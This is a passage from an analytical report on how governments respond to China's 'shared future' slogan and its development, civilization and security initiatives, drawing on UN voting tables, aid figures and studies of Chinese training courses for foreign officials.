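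The paragraph at issue is the fifth in each preamble. The table gives the committee's votes on it.

| Year | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No first placement of weapons | 114 | 42 | 10 |
| 2024 | Further practical measures | 106 | 50 | 8 |
| 2025 | No first placement of weapons | 110 | 50 | 7 |
| 2025 | Further practical measures | 112 | 49 | 6 |

The 2019 figures come from an account published by the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the 2025 figures come from the United Nations voting record. The full General Assembly then kept the paragraph by 110 votes to 51 in the first resolution and 112 to 50 in the second, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The 2024 figures come from the same group.

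China wins these votes comfortably, but it has not gained supporters. Of the ten countries that abstained in 2019, seven voted against the paragraph in 2025, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Beijing still has the support of most developing countries, but nearly all the rich democracies that once abstained now vote against it.

It is uncertain how much these votes concern the slogan. The paragraph also calls for practical measures towards agreements on space weapons, and its sponsor, Russia, invaded Ukraine between the first vote and the last. Of the 50 states that voted against the paragraph in the "no first placement" text in 2025, 49 also voted against the whole resolution. In the machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, explains their opposition. It objects that nobody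 has defined a space weapon or found a way to verify a ban, and it mentions Russia's possible plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but it does not mention a shared future. Supporters had other motives too. Mexico said it backed the "no first placement" text because preventing an arms race in space is urgent.

India was the only country to vote against the paragraph in both resolutions and then for both resolutions as a whole. Its objection must have been to the paragraph, and its earlier statements leave little doubt about which words it disliked.

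### The dispute over the UN's 75th anniversary

The sharpest dispute arose in 2020, over a sentence that did not contain the slogan. UN members were negotiating a declaration for the organization's 75th anniversary, with diplomats from Qatar and Sweden guiding the talks. An early draft promised to strengthen global governance for the common good of present and future generations. A later draft added "and to realize our shared vision for a common future", according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

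Because of the pandemic, the diplomats were using a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. An Indian official told The Wire that the new words appeared only in the final draft of 17 June, when the silence period had begun and nobody could negotiate over them. On 23 June Britain objected on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. The six, whose letter did not mention China, wanted the declaration to refer to a better future "as envisaged in the preamble of the UN Charter".

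China, Russia, Pakistan and Syria objected to the change. China pointed out that the disputed words came from a resolution the Assembly had passed the year before to plan the anniversary. On 25 June the Assembly's president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande of Nigeria, proposed the wording "for the common future of present and coming generations", and nobody blocked it. World leaders adopted the declaration on 21 September, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the High-level Commemoration of the 75th Anniversary* (2020).

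An Indian official called the result a vindication, though the compromise kept the words "common future" and dropped only "shared vision". UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, argued in its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution* that the whole objection was misguided. It said the phrase was far older than China's use of it and had been common in UN documents since the 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development. British ministers and the Scouts had used it too. UNA-UK added that nobody objects to the opening of the UN Charter, "We the peoples", even though it echoes the American constitution.

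UNA-UK was right about the words, which are too ordinary to belong to anyone. The six governments had a better case on procedure, since a government that first sees wording just as the silence period begins must either accept it or object publicly. And once Beijing counts every appearance of "shared future" as support for Xi, a diplomat who merely thinks that humanity shares a future has to worry about saying so.

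India drew attention as the only one of the six objectors outside the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Chinese and Indian soldiers had just fought on their disputed border, with the first deaths there in 45 years. Indian officials denied that the clash was the reason for the objection. They said that India opposed putting anyone's "political ideology" in UN documents, that it had abstained in Geneva on the same grounds that week, and that in May it had backed Japan against a similar Chinese attempt in the Asia-Pacific group. India was still voting against the phrase five years later, which supports their account, at least on consistency.

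Akbaruddin had left the ambassador's post that spring, India Writes reported. He gave a fuller account of the background in *India-China dynamics in multilateral and minilateral organizations* (2023), a podcast from the American think tank Brookings. China, he said, had been filling UN resolutions with Xi's phrases, and the United States let them through, even in Security Council texts on Afghanistan. India was quicker to object because one of the phrases was the Belt and Road, which it opposed on sovereignty grounds. The United States took two or three years to understand. Diplomats would see "win-win" in a draft and ask what could be wrong with it. After that, he said, it was difficult to "claw back" the language, but the resolutions "have been cleansed".

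The outer-space votes show that this last claim goes too far. It may well be true of texts that need Western consent, such as those of the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. But in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, China and Russia have kept their paragraph.

### Who supports the Global Governance Initiative

The Chinese government reports much broader support for the GGI, its 2025 proposal for reforming international institutions. In a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, Cheng (2026) cites the June 2026 white paper's claim that "nearly 160 countries and international organizations" support the GGI. This figure combines countries and organizations without a separate count for each. "Support" is also undefined, so a signed declaration and a friendly sentence in a communiqué may count equally.

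The Group of Friends of Global Governance, which China set up at the UN on 9 December 2025, is easier to check because its founders gave their names. Friends of Socialist China's *Group of Friends of Global Governance launched at UN* reprints their joint statement, which lists 43 members, including China and Palestine (not a full UN member), but CGTN reported "nearly 40" founders. By June 2026 the white paper put membership at over 60 countries. Li's (2026) *China's vision resonates with global partners*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, says representatives of more than 60 countries attended the group's meeting in New York that May. Governments can attend a meeting without joining, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

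Either way, the group is much smaller than the 110 or so governments that vote to keep the phrase in the space resolutions. Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam were not among the founders, though some may have joined since. Nigeria, which Tugendhat had counted among the initiative's early supporters, was not a founder either. The founders did include Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, and Kenya and Morocco, which also have close ties to Washington.

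Joining requires almost nothing of a government. The founders committed themselves to "deepening dialogue and coordination" and to "amplifying our collective voice", and the joint statement mentions no dues or binding duties. It does reaffirm respect for every state's territorial integrity and the rule against using force. Belarus, which let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory, and North Korea, which sent soldiers to fight on Russia's side, both signed it.

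Members do let China speak on their behalf. Two days after the launch, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, delivered a joint statement on UN reform for all 43. According to Li, it said that reform should go beyond cutting budgets and staff and should reflect the concerns of developing countries. A small government with three or four diplomats in New York might welcome this, since it gets a hearing without doing the drafting. The arrangement is more valuable to China, which can present its position as that of more than a fifth of the UN's members.

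So far Beijing has used the group for fairly mild ends, but the agenda is growing. At the May meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed nine directions for reform, from peacekeeping to AI. One of them would have the Security Council avoid the "forced push" of obviously controversial proposals, which would protect any government with a friend on the Council willing to call a resolution controversial. According to the Chinese account, participants agreed that the nine directions were in line with the UN's own reform plans. Pakistan's foreign minister praised the GGI for seeking to improve the international system, not replace it, which is the reform reading. If members ever make China change one of the nine directions, that would suggest the group negotiates over China's proposals rather than just endorsing them.

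### Communities with one country or one region

China also declares "communities of shared future" with individual countries and regional groups. Laos and Cambodia each signed a five-year action plan for one in 2019. In 2024, Serbia became the first European country to declare one with China. That August, the Lancang-Mekong group, made up of China and five downstream countries, agreed to build "a Community of Shared Future of Peace and Prosperity". RSIS's *The “Community with a Shared Future”* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, examined the text of that agreement and a similar document from the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO).

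China has built dams on the upper Mekong that affect farmers and fishermen in all the countries downstream. The ministers discussed water management and dam safety, but the RSIS commentary notes that neither their communiqué nor the official media of the member countries mentioned any harm from China's dams. Neither mentioned the civil war in Myanmar, whose military government had sent its foreign minister. RSIS concludes that China expects its partners to emphasize cooperation and avoid discussing disputes publicly. In return, China is more conciliatory towards them and often builds them infrastructure.

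The endorsements themselves are a poor guide to how close a country is to Beijing, as a comparison of five Asian governments shows.

| | China's Human Rights Council texts | Outer-space paragraph, 2025 | Founder of the Group of Friends | Regional declaration, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | No vote in 2018 | For | Yes | Mekong group |
| Cambodia | Sponsored the 2018 draft | For | No | Mekong group |
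| Vietnam | No vote in 2018 | For | No | Mekong group |
| Philippines | For in 2018 | Abstained | No | Not a member of either group |
| India | Abstained in 2020 | Against | No | SCO |

Cambodia is one of China's closest partners, while Vietnam has fought a war with China and still disputes islands with it. The only difference between them in this table is that Cambodia sponsored a draft in Geneva.

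### Vietnam: signing and hedging

Vietnam resisted declaring a community with China for years before agreeing to one when Xi visited Hanoi in December 2023. The Chinese text of the joint statement uses *mingyun gongtongti*, which contains the word for destiny. The Vietnamese text uses *cộng đồng chia sẻ tương lai*, roughly "a community that shares a future", even though Vietnamese has a word for destiny. Each government could therefore present the agreement to suit its own public, China as a neighbour's acceptance of Xi's formulation and Vietnam as something that sounded more like cooperation than fate.

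Vietnam signed, but it has also done much that Beijing dislikes. It had raised its relations with the United States to the highest level that September, and RSIS notes that it has also pushed back against China's maritime claims and drawn closer to the Philippines, including on defence. China has not punished Vietnam as it has punished others. RSIS attributes this to careful management, in which Hanoi gives China "face" by endorsing the slogan and signing cooperation agreements, and Beijing overlooks some of what it dislikes.

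This explanation is plausible, but it may overstate the endorsement's effect. Vietnam is also ruled by a communist party, trades heavily with China, and has no military alliance with Washington. Beijing would have good reasons to treat it more gently than the Philippines even if Hanoi had never signed. If signing did help, Vietnam conceded little in return, because it had already softened the phrase it endorsed.

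Laos has less room to bargain because it is a small, poor, landlocked country that depends on China for much of its investment. Its action plan covers roughly the same subjects as Xi's Geneva speech, from security to the environment, and Laos has supported Chinese positions in most of the forums described here. But there is no sign that the plan created Laos's dependence on China or that Laos would behave very differently without it.

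### India: refusing and being refused

If refusing the slogan had consequences, India should be facing them. China has certainly obstructed India at the UN and elsewhere. In the Brookings podcast, Akbaruddin says China has become the main opponent of any Security Council reform, a role that Italy, Argentina and Pakistan used to play. He also says India needed four attempts over many years to get the Council to list Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani militant group, as a terrorist. The journalist Indrani Bagchi adds that China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls trade in nuclear materials. She thinks Beijing has decided to make no concessions to India in international organizations.

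Most of these disputes have little to do with the slogan. Chinese diplomats walked out of a meeting on India's nuclear trade in 2008, five years before Xi's Moscow speech. China's partnership with Pakistan, India's enemy, explains the dispute over Azhar. And China would not give India, its Asian rival, a permanent seat just because India had praised a community of common destiny. Akbaruddin acknowledges that in 30 years he never heard an American diplomat at the UN speak up for India's seat either, whatever American presidents said elsewhere.

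India and China have also continued to work together despite the refusal. India boycotted the Belt and Road but joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed and which has its headquarters in Beijing. According to Akbaruddin, India is the bank's second-largest contributor. He says India treated the two differently because the bank rests on a treaty that India helped to negotiate, whereas the Belt and Road is a "hub and spoke arrangement" in which China decides what to fund. At the international body that polices money laundering, India backed China for the presidency, and Pakistan stayed on a watch list. In August 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still presenting the slogan to Indian readers as proof that China did not want to hold their country back.

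India has even endorsed the phrase itself. RSIS notes that in July 2024 all the members of the SCO, including India, signed a declaration in favour of a "community of common destiny for mankind". This was much closer to Xi's wording than the sentence India had helped remove from the anniversary declaration. Akbaruddin had explained in 2023 how India comes to accept such language. He said India treats the SCO as a regional club that is useful for dealing with Afghanistan, and different officials handle it. By his account, the Russians and Central Asians accept Chinese wording easily and India has little to trade for their support, whereas in New York the Americans, Japanese and Europeans join India in objecting.

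When India chaired the G20 in 2023, it wanted to use *vasudhaiva kutumbakam*, a Sanskrit phrase meaning "the world is one family", in the group's documents. Bagchi recalls that China objected. The phrase means nearly the same thing as China's own, so the dispute must have been about which country proposed it. This makes it harder to take seriously Li Song's complaint that other countries oppose the Chinese phrase only because China proposed it.

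### What China punishes

Beijing does retaliate against other governments. RSIS lists Chinese boycotts and unofficial sanctions against South Korea in 2017 over an American missile defence system, a halt in rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain, and the harassment of Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. Each case followed a specific action by the other government on territory or security, and none was punishment for declining to praise the slogan. The Japanese case also predates Xi's leadership.

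The votes suggest the same. Hungary was China's closest partner in the European Union in 2025 and had attracted some of the largest Chinese factories there. It voted against both space paragraphs with the rest of the EU. Serbia voted for both resolutions as a whole but took no part in the vote on either paragraph. There are no reports that either country faced consequences for this.

This counts against a strong version of the order reading, in which the slogan works as an oath of allegiance and Beijing tracks who has taken it. It fits the branding reading better, since a government that wants prestige will collect endorsements and ignore refusals. But the South Korean case supports the order reading. The missile system was an arrangement between Seoul and Washington, and the Party's rule in China did not depend on it. China argued that the system's radar could see into its territory and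 weaken its nuclear deterrent, which is a real concern. Even so, Beijing was trying to make a neighbour give up a defence it had chosen, and if enough such attempts succeeded, China's neighbours would in effect be deferring to it.

### Agreement, courtesy or payment

Some governments probably mean what they sign. Cuba supports the slogan wherever it comes up, and its foreign minister endorsed it by name at the May 2026 meeting. Cuba is under American sanctions, so it has good reason to like a doctrine that condemns them. Many African and Asian governments have wanted more votes in international institutions and less criticism over human rights since long before Xi asked for their support.

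Other governments' support for the phrase depends on their relations with China. The Philippines voted for China's human rights text in 2018, when President Rodrigo Duterte was courting Beijing, and abstained on the phrase in 2025, after repeated clashes with China at sea. Its vote changed because relations had worsened, not because it had changed its view of mankind's interdependence. Support that can disappear after one election is a weak basis for a lasting order.

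It is harder to prove that governments endorse the slogan in return for something, because they rarely admit to it. Indian officials told The Wire that China only sometimes gets its phrases into resolutions, since diplomats negotiate the texts "on quid pro quo basis". RSIS describes a clearer exchange in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh government kept quiet when China detained ethnic Kazakhs along with Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and it received assurances about its sovereignty and continued investment. Kazakhstan has also endorsed the slogan, but its silence about the detentions surely mattered more to Beijing.

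On the Mekong, too, downstream governments have strong reasons to complain about China's dams but often stay silent, which comes close to this report's definition of deference. China could get that silence without any slogan, because it controls the upper river and pays for roads and railways downstream.

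## Money, projects and training under the development and civilization initiatives

China was paying for roads and railways abroad long before Xi announced the Global Development Initiative (GDI) in 2021. Working out what the initiative added requires separating the money that came with it from existing funding, and the official figures make this harder than it should be.

### How the GDI works

The GDI's declared aim is to speed up the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, a set of 17 goals on poverty, hunger and other problems that all UN members adopted in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Global Development Initiative* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists eight priorities: poverty, food security, COVID-19 and vaccines, development finance, climate change and green development, industrialization, the digital economy, and connectivity. The projects are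 often modest. China sends emergency food under the food security priority, and it has handed out tablet computers under connectivity.

China's UN mission set up a Group of Friends of the GDI in January 2022. By September 2026 it had 88 members, according to Xinhua's *How China's Global Development Initiative serves as a public good* (2026). The group holds meetings and issues joint statements at the UN.

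The projects go through the China International Development Cooperation Agency (CIDCA), the country's foreign aid agency. It keeps a "project pool", which is a list of projects it has chosen to support, and a "capital pool" to help pay for them. Foreign governments and international organizations can contribute to either. The main fund China advertises is the $4 billion Global Development and South-South Cooperation Fund.

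### New money and old projects

Three billion of those four billion dollars predate the GDI. China set up a $3 billion fund for cooperation among developing countries in 2015, then added $1 billion and renamed the fund. It also promised a separate $10 billion fund for GDI projects. The Congressional Research Service therefore puts the amount China has pledged, rather than spent, under the initiative at $11 billion or more.

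Chinese officials prefer to cite a larger figure. In July 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a meeting in Beijing that China had "mobilized" more than $23 billion in five years, according to China Daily's *More support pledged as GDI marks fifth year* (2026). In development finance, "mobilized" can cover loans and other people's money as well as a donor's own grants. Xinhua gives two examples of the funds involved, the $4 billion fund and a UN peace and development fund to which China had committed $200 million by 2020 and has since promised an unspecified amount more. Most of the $23 billion probably came from other sources. China's State Council Information Office describes the total only as development funds "of various types".

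The reported counts of projects and trainees also vary. People's Daily's *China takes decisive action to advance global development* (2026) reported more than 2,000 projects the day after Xinhua reported more than 1,800.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Projects | People trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | State Council Information Office | Over 200 | Not given |
| August 2025 | Chinese figures in the Congressional Research Service briefing | About 1,100 | Not given |
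| June 2026 | State Council Information Office | Over 1,800 | 80,000 |
| July 2026 | Wang Yi, in China Daily | Over 1,800 | Over 200,000 |
| 22 September 2026 | Xinhua | Over 1,800 | Over 200,000 |
| 23 September 2026 | People's Daily | Over 2,000 | Not given |

China can't have trained 120,000 people between June and July. The lower figure covers people trained "within the framework of the initiative", and Wang may have been counting everyone from developing countries whom China trained in those years. A "project" can also be very small. Nearly 700 of the 1,100 projects in August 2025 were for "human development", a category that seems to include courses. One of the GDI's projects was a set of workshops on how African countries could export to China.

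The average project would have cost about $13 million if all $23 billion had gone to the 1,800 projects, or about $2.2 million if the $4 billion fund had paid for everything. These averages are rough and hypothetical, and a workshop must cost far less than a school. But a single Belt and Road railway can cost billions, so the GDI is clearly a different kind of programme.

Officials do not keep the Global Development Initiative (GDI) and the Belt and Road apart. Xinhua's list of the GDI's benefits includes the China-Laos Railway, which the State Council Information Office had presented in 2023 as a Belt and Road achievement. It also includes a vocational course for Indonesians, run with a Chinese cement company, that began in 2019, two years before the GDI existed. Juncao, a Chinese technique for growing mushrooms on grass, appears under the Belt and Road in the June 2026 white paper and under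 the GDI in Xinhua's article three months later.

Zhou (2026), in *China's Global Initiatives*, finds this pattern throughout the GDI and the Global Security Initiative. Officials have "retroactively subsumed" existing funds, forums and activities into both, and few of the mechanisms are new. Zhou judges the resources and results of the new ones, such as the Group of Friends, to be modest. This is close to what we would expect if the branding reading were correct.

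Projects given the label can still do some good. People's Daily credits a programme that China runs with UNICEF in Laos with saving thousands of severely malnourished children. Their parents have no reason to care which initiative it belongs to, but labelling projects after the fact matters to a government that wants a say in what China funds. The consultancy Development Reimagined reports in *Maximizing Africa's Engagement with China's Global Development Initiative* (2025) that China promised Africa 1,000 GDI projects in 2021, but it counted only 150 to 200 under way four years later. It warns that retrospective labelling gives African governments less influence over the results, and finds that international organizations can apply for GDI money more easily than African governments can.

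Its count is hard to reconcile with that of the Congressional Research Service, which puts more than 350 projects, a third of the initiative's total, in Africa. Perhaps only one of the counts includes finished projects and short courses.

### How much money this is

Even the $23 billion is small beside what China used to lend.

| Flow | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| "Mobilized" under the GDI, 2021–2026 | $23 billion | $4.6 billion |
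| All Chinese development finance, 2013–2021 | $794 billion | $88 billion |
| The aid-like part of Chinese finance, 2000–2023 | $137 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Aid from the main OECD donors, 2025 | $174.3 billion | $174.3 billion |

The two totals for Chinese finance come from AidData, an American research group, as cited by the Congressional Research Service and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). From 2013 to 2021, China committed on average as much money about every three months as it says it has mobilized under the GDI in five years. Angola alone received $45 billion over two decades, about twice the GDI's total.

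However, the GDI's yearly average is close to the $5.7 billion a year that China has typically given in grants and cheap loans, as one would expect if the GDI were largely a new name for the aid budget. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody outside the Chinese government knows what the $23 billion includes.

China's lending had already fallen when the GDI appeared. Chinese lenders promised African borrowers more than $10 billion a year in the early years of the Belt and Road, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center, but $4.61 billion in 2023. The latest annual figure from the centre's *Global China Initiative* is just under $2.1 billion. The centre (2025) doubts that Chinese development finance worldwide will return to its 2015–2017 peak.

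Mardell (2026) finds that Chinese companies' contracts, investments and trade with Belt and Road countries have continued to grow even as lending by China's state policy banks has shrunk sharply, so China is not withdrawing. Host governments, commercial lenders and development banks now carry more of the cost. By Beijing's count, China is the main trading partner of more than 160 countries and regions. A government that gives way to China is more likely to be protecting that trade than its access to GDI workshops.

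China gives little aid compared with other donors. Zhou puts Chinese aid in 2025 at several billion dollars. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that the main donor countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, gave $174.3 billion that year, even after a record 23.1% cut. Germany, the largest donor, gave $29.1 billion. From 2013 to 2018, China's aid totaled about $42 billion, while the United States committed an estimated $48 billion in 2018 alone.

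The American aid cuts provided a test of the order reading. In July 2025 Washington closed USAID, its main aid agency, and American aid fell by 56.9% that year. The OECD (2026) expects total aid to fall by another 5.8% in 2026. A government that wanted other states to rely on it would have had good reason to replace the lost aid, and health programmes would have been a popular place to start. But USAID had spent $12 billion on public health in 2023, more than twice China's average total annual aid, and SIPRI concludes that China is neither willing nor able to fill the gap.

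China's limited ability to replace USAID weakens the test. CIDCA had about 100 staff in 2021, while USAID had more than 10,000 and worked through thousands of partner organizations. Even if China had badly wanted to replace USAID, it could not have done so in a year. But it could have begun, and SIPRI describes the extra Chinese support as a tiny fraction of what the Americans used to provide. Devex's *Is China headed toward becoming the next aid superpower* finds great potential in China's aid but no move in that direction yet, and EBA (2026), from a Swedish group that evaluates aid, rejects the idea that Beijing is remaking the aid system in its own image.

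The distribution of the money also counts against the order reading, which predicts large sums for the countries whose deference matters most. GDI projects are scattered across six continents, in countries including Eritrea, Peru, Syria and Singapore, which has little need for development aid. China's older loans fit the prediction better, because many went to oil producers and strategic partners such as Russia, Venezuela, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

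The reform reading does a little better. If it were right, we would expect more money to go through UN bodies that other countries help control, and UN agencies have carried out some GDI projects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls this co-opting the UN, since China gains legitimacy and shares the costs. Zhou sees China's borrowing of UN goals partly as a sign that Beijing thinks highly of the existing development system. Both could be right. But CIDCA decides which projects enter the pool, which counts against the reform reading. If Beijing wanted developing countries to have more say, it could have given them seats on the board of the $10 billion fund.

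### Can a country reshape the order cheaply?

In June 2026, a week after China published its white paper on global governance, Chatham House argued that every major architect of an international order has spent heavily on the role. After the Second World War, the United States financed Europe's reconstruction through the Marshall Plan, supported new international institutions and guaranteed its allies' security. China's white paper sets out many principles but no major new financial commitments. Chatham House attributes their absence to slower growth and to Beijing's wish to spend on technology at home.

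Chatham House also offers a reply to the obvious conclusion that China isn't serious about leading. Beijing has long said that it doesn't want the responsibilities the United States took on, so the Marshall Plan may be the wrong comparison. China may instead want influence over norms, meaning what other governments consider legitimate in matters such as sovereignty, development and security. That kind of influence costs much less, because China would not need to provide most of the world's public goods if it could help decide the principles by which others provided them.

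The reply is plausible, but a government that only wanted prestige would also publish principles and keep its money. Chatham House adds that leadership on norms needs credibility, which often depends on tangible commitments. A senior UN official made a similar point at the GDI's anniversary meeting, saying that the task now was "not to invent" but to scale up and find the money.

Counting only aid misses the tariff revenue China gives up. According to Xinhua, China has charged no tariffs since May 2026 on goods from the 53 African countries that have diplomatic relations with it. Access to a market that size could be worth more to some exporters than any GDI project. Eswatini, the only one of Africa's 54 UN members left out, recognizes Taiwan. So China requires agreement about Taiwan, as both the order reading and the regime-protection reading would predict, but it doesn't require countries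 to endorse the slogan.

The Global Civilization Initiative (GCI) is aimed at people who form norms, such as party leaders, officials and journalists. This is what we would expect if Beijing does want to change norms cheaply.

### Whose values are universal?

The GCI calls on countries to respect the diversity of civilizations, value both continuity and change in their own, increase exchanges between their peoples, and promote the "common values of humanity". Only the last is controversial, because it lets each country decide what democracy and freedom mean and forbids others to impose a different meaning.

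The civilization initiative's case against imposing values combines two claims. The first, that societies understand freedom differently, is true. The second, that outsiders therefore have no business judging how a government treats its people, doesn't follow. People have also disagreed about whether slavery is wrong, and few would conclude that outsiders can't judge it. The rule against imposing values is also supposed to bind every country, whatever its traditions, so the initiative depends on at least one universal value.

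A defender could answer that the rule concerns relations between states and isn't a moral theory. Many former colonies have good reason to want such a rule, because European governments justified conquest as a civilizing mission. But on that reading, the GCI restates the old principle of non-interference in cultural terms, with the same consequences for human rights. Suppose a government jails a journalist for reporting on corruption. A foreign government or a UN body can object that the state has broken a universal standard of free expression, but if the meaning of free expression depends on civilization, the jailing government can answer that its own tradition puts social harmony first.

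In practice, the government also defines the tradition. The journalist belongs to the same civilization as the officials who jailed her, but may understand it differently. In Taiwan, people of largely Chinese heritage elect their leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese civilization requires one-party rule.

R. Evan Ellis of the US Army War College, quoted by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, thinks this relativism appeals to regimes "that desire to do what they wish". He also suspects that talk of civilizations flatters states with links to ancient empires, such as Iran, Egypt and Turkey, at the expense of a young country like the United States. His first point closely matches the regime-protection reading. If China wanted to set the world's rules, it might find this relativism inconvenient, since other countries could also use it to refuse Chinese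 values.

### Dialogues and a UN day

The GCI's programmes are mostly meetings. In July 2025, more than 600 people from about 140 countries and regions attended the opening in Beijing of a ministerial meeting on dialogue among civilizations. The meeting produced a declaration and a list of 110 actions. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, found that the resulting action plan concentrated on developing countries and that a state-media video of the participants had attracted 247 views.

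China's clearest diplomatic success under the GCI came in June 2024, when the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that China had promoted, making 10 June the International Day for Dialogue Among Civilizations. By contrast, governments fight every year over the slogan in the resolutions on outer space. Little was at stake in the June vote, because governments that reject China's views on human rights could support a day for dialogue without giving up anything.

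Much of the rest is older than the GCI. The initiative was six months old when the State Council Information Office described its work in September 2023, but the office's list included about 2,000 cultural events held in 2017 and Spring Festival celebrations that China had been organizing abroad for more than 20 years. The branding reading explains this list very well.

Contacts with foreign political parties are more substantial. In 2023 the Party offered to invite 200 Arab party leaders, think-tank staff and media representatives to China every year, and Xi later announced a China-Arab centre for the GCI. The Review Commission thought these exchanges could become a useful tool of influence if they took place. It also reported that many governments in the Middle East were unaware of the three initiatives China had launched by then.

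### What foreign officials learn in Chinese courses

The best evidence about China's training comes from 1,691 files from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, which Niva Yau examined in the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* (2024). The files describe 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had apparently forced the teaching online. The courses had 21,123 participants, nearly all from developing countries. Most courses were designed for 25 people, and about three-quarters lasted around two or three weeks. The ministry contracted 111 organizations to run them.

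Each file gives a course's title, aims, invited countries, outline and teachers. Yau sorted the courses into six groups of her own devising.

| Yau's category | Share of courses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly authoritarian | 25% | State control of the media, information and the population |
| Potentially authoritarian | 10% | Technology that could also help a state watch its citizens |
| Infrastructure and resource access | 22% | Mining, copper processing, renewable energy |
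| Security access | 5% | Satellite imagery, aviation emergencies |
| Information operation access | 2% | Chinese language and culture |
| Others | 35% | Soybeans, pest control, preschools |

Yau found political content outside the first two groups as well. Even courses on beekeeping and bamboo forestry opened with the principles from the latest Party meetings. In a seminar on managing ports for officials from Central and Eastern Europe, at least two or three of the 15 topics had nothing to do with ports and covered subjects such as China's economic reforms, its fight against poverty and its handling of the pandemic. According to Yau, participants heard that China owed its success to its political system, whatever they had come to study.

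Most courses also required participants to report in advance on recent developments in their field at home, their country's work with other foreign partners, and ideas for cooperating with China. Yau regards these reports as a steady supply of intelligence, since Beijing can learn from them which officials are knowledgeable and willing to help. They could also be an ordinary way to prepare a course and find customers, although the question about other foreign partners goes beyond what a teacher of port management needs to know.

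Yau's evidence bears on an older disagreement about whether the Party tries to export its system. Weiss argued that it doesn't, and Edel and Shullman argued that it does. A quarter of these courses taught practices that liberal democracies regard as direct violations of personal freedom, which is hard to describe as merely selling equipment. However, the files contain no demand from Beijing that anyone apply the lessons.

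The files have limits, and Yau is open about most of them. They come from one ministry, although at least 11 ministries and Party departments train foreign officials. They contain course outlines but not lectures, so Yau looked up what the teachers had said elsewhere. Ding Yifan, one of six teachers on the ports course, claimed in a 2017 online lecture that multi-party politics would break China apart and lead to civil war. This shows what sort of person the ministry hired, but not that he repeated the claim to the port managers he taught. Two or three topics out of 15 may be no more than the national boasting common in any government's courses for foreign visitors.

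These courses took place before the GCI existed. China began training foreign officials with the UN in 1981 and on its own in 1998. It trained more than 200,000 people between 2013 and 2018, or at least 33,000 a year. Even by Wang Yi's higher figure, it trained only about 40,000 a year in the GDI's first five years. The initiatives gave this existing training a new name and perhaps a little more money.

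The training fits the regime-protection reading better than any other. That reading predicts modest spending on training foreign officials, parties, media and police, because officials who come home believing that one-party rule works are less likely to criticize it. China now trains all four groups, though police training belongs mostly to the Global Security Initiative. The Party's International Liaison Department, which handles relations with foreign parties, used to teach the Party's methods of government only to similar ruling parties, such as Vietnam's. It now teaches parties in democracies too, and in 2022 a Chinese-backed leadership school opened in Tanzania.

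The courses on mining and infrastructure could serve a larger ambition, because engineers who learn Chinese standards may later buy Chinese equipment. But Germany and Japan would welcome similar sales of their own equipment, and buying from a country isn't the same as deferring to it. Yau thinks the training helps China turn an order based on democracy and individual rights into a "values-agnostic" one that suits its rise under the Party. An order without agreed values would make the Party safer, but Yau's description doesn't put China at the centre of it.

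All of this concerns what China teaches. Yau's study did not examine whether trainees behave differently afterwards, which she thinks will depend heavily on local interests and politics. She mentions countries that have borrowed from China's internet controls, citing reports about Thailand and Vietnam, but neither case is good evidence that the courses work. Vietnam's rulers have their own reasons to censor, and Thailand's rules date from a period of military-backed government. China also trains people in countries where it lends, builds and trades, so a government that moves closer to Beijing may be responding to the money rather than the training.

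A convincing test would compare officials who took a course with similar officials who were invited but didn't go, and track the laws both groups drafted and the contracts they signed. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret, because embassies choose the participants and have good reason to invite people who already like China.

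## Policing and mediation under the security initiative

China's Global Security Initiative (GSI) has so far involved police officers much more than soldiers. Xi launched it on 21 April 2022, eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the fullest official account, *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), three days before the first anniversary of the invasion.

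### Six commitments and "indivisible security"

The ministry asks countries to seek security together, respect sovereignty and territorial integrity, and abide by the UN Charter. It also asks them to take all countries' "legitimate security concerns" seriously, settle disputes through dialogue, and prepare for threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks as well as war. These six commitments can conflict. In 2022 Ukraine could appeal to territorial integrity, while Russia could say that NATO's expansion had ignored its legitimate concerns. The ministry describes respect for sovereignty as the "basic premise" and attention to security concerns as "an important principle". This may mean sovereignty comes first, but the ministry doesn't explain what a government should do when it has to choose between them.

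The concept paper links these concerns to "indivisible security", the principle that no country should make itself safer at the expense of others. The Soviet Union and Western governments endorsed this principle in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In 1999 Russia and Western governments reaffirmed it, along with each state's right to choose its own alliances. Before invading Ukraine, Moscow cited the principle to demand that NATO stop expanding, and played down the right to choose alliances. Zha (2023) points out in *The Chinese Offer of a Global Security Initiative* that the phrase had become more common in Russian usage.

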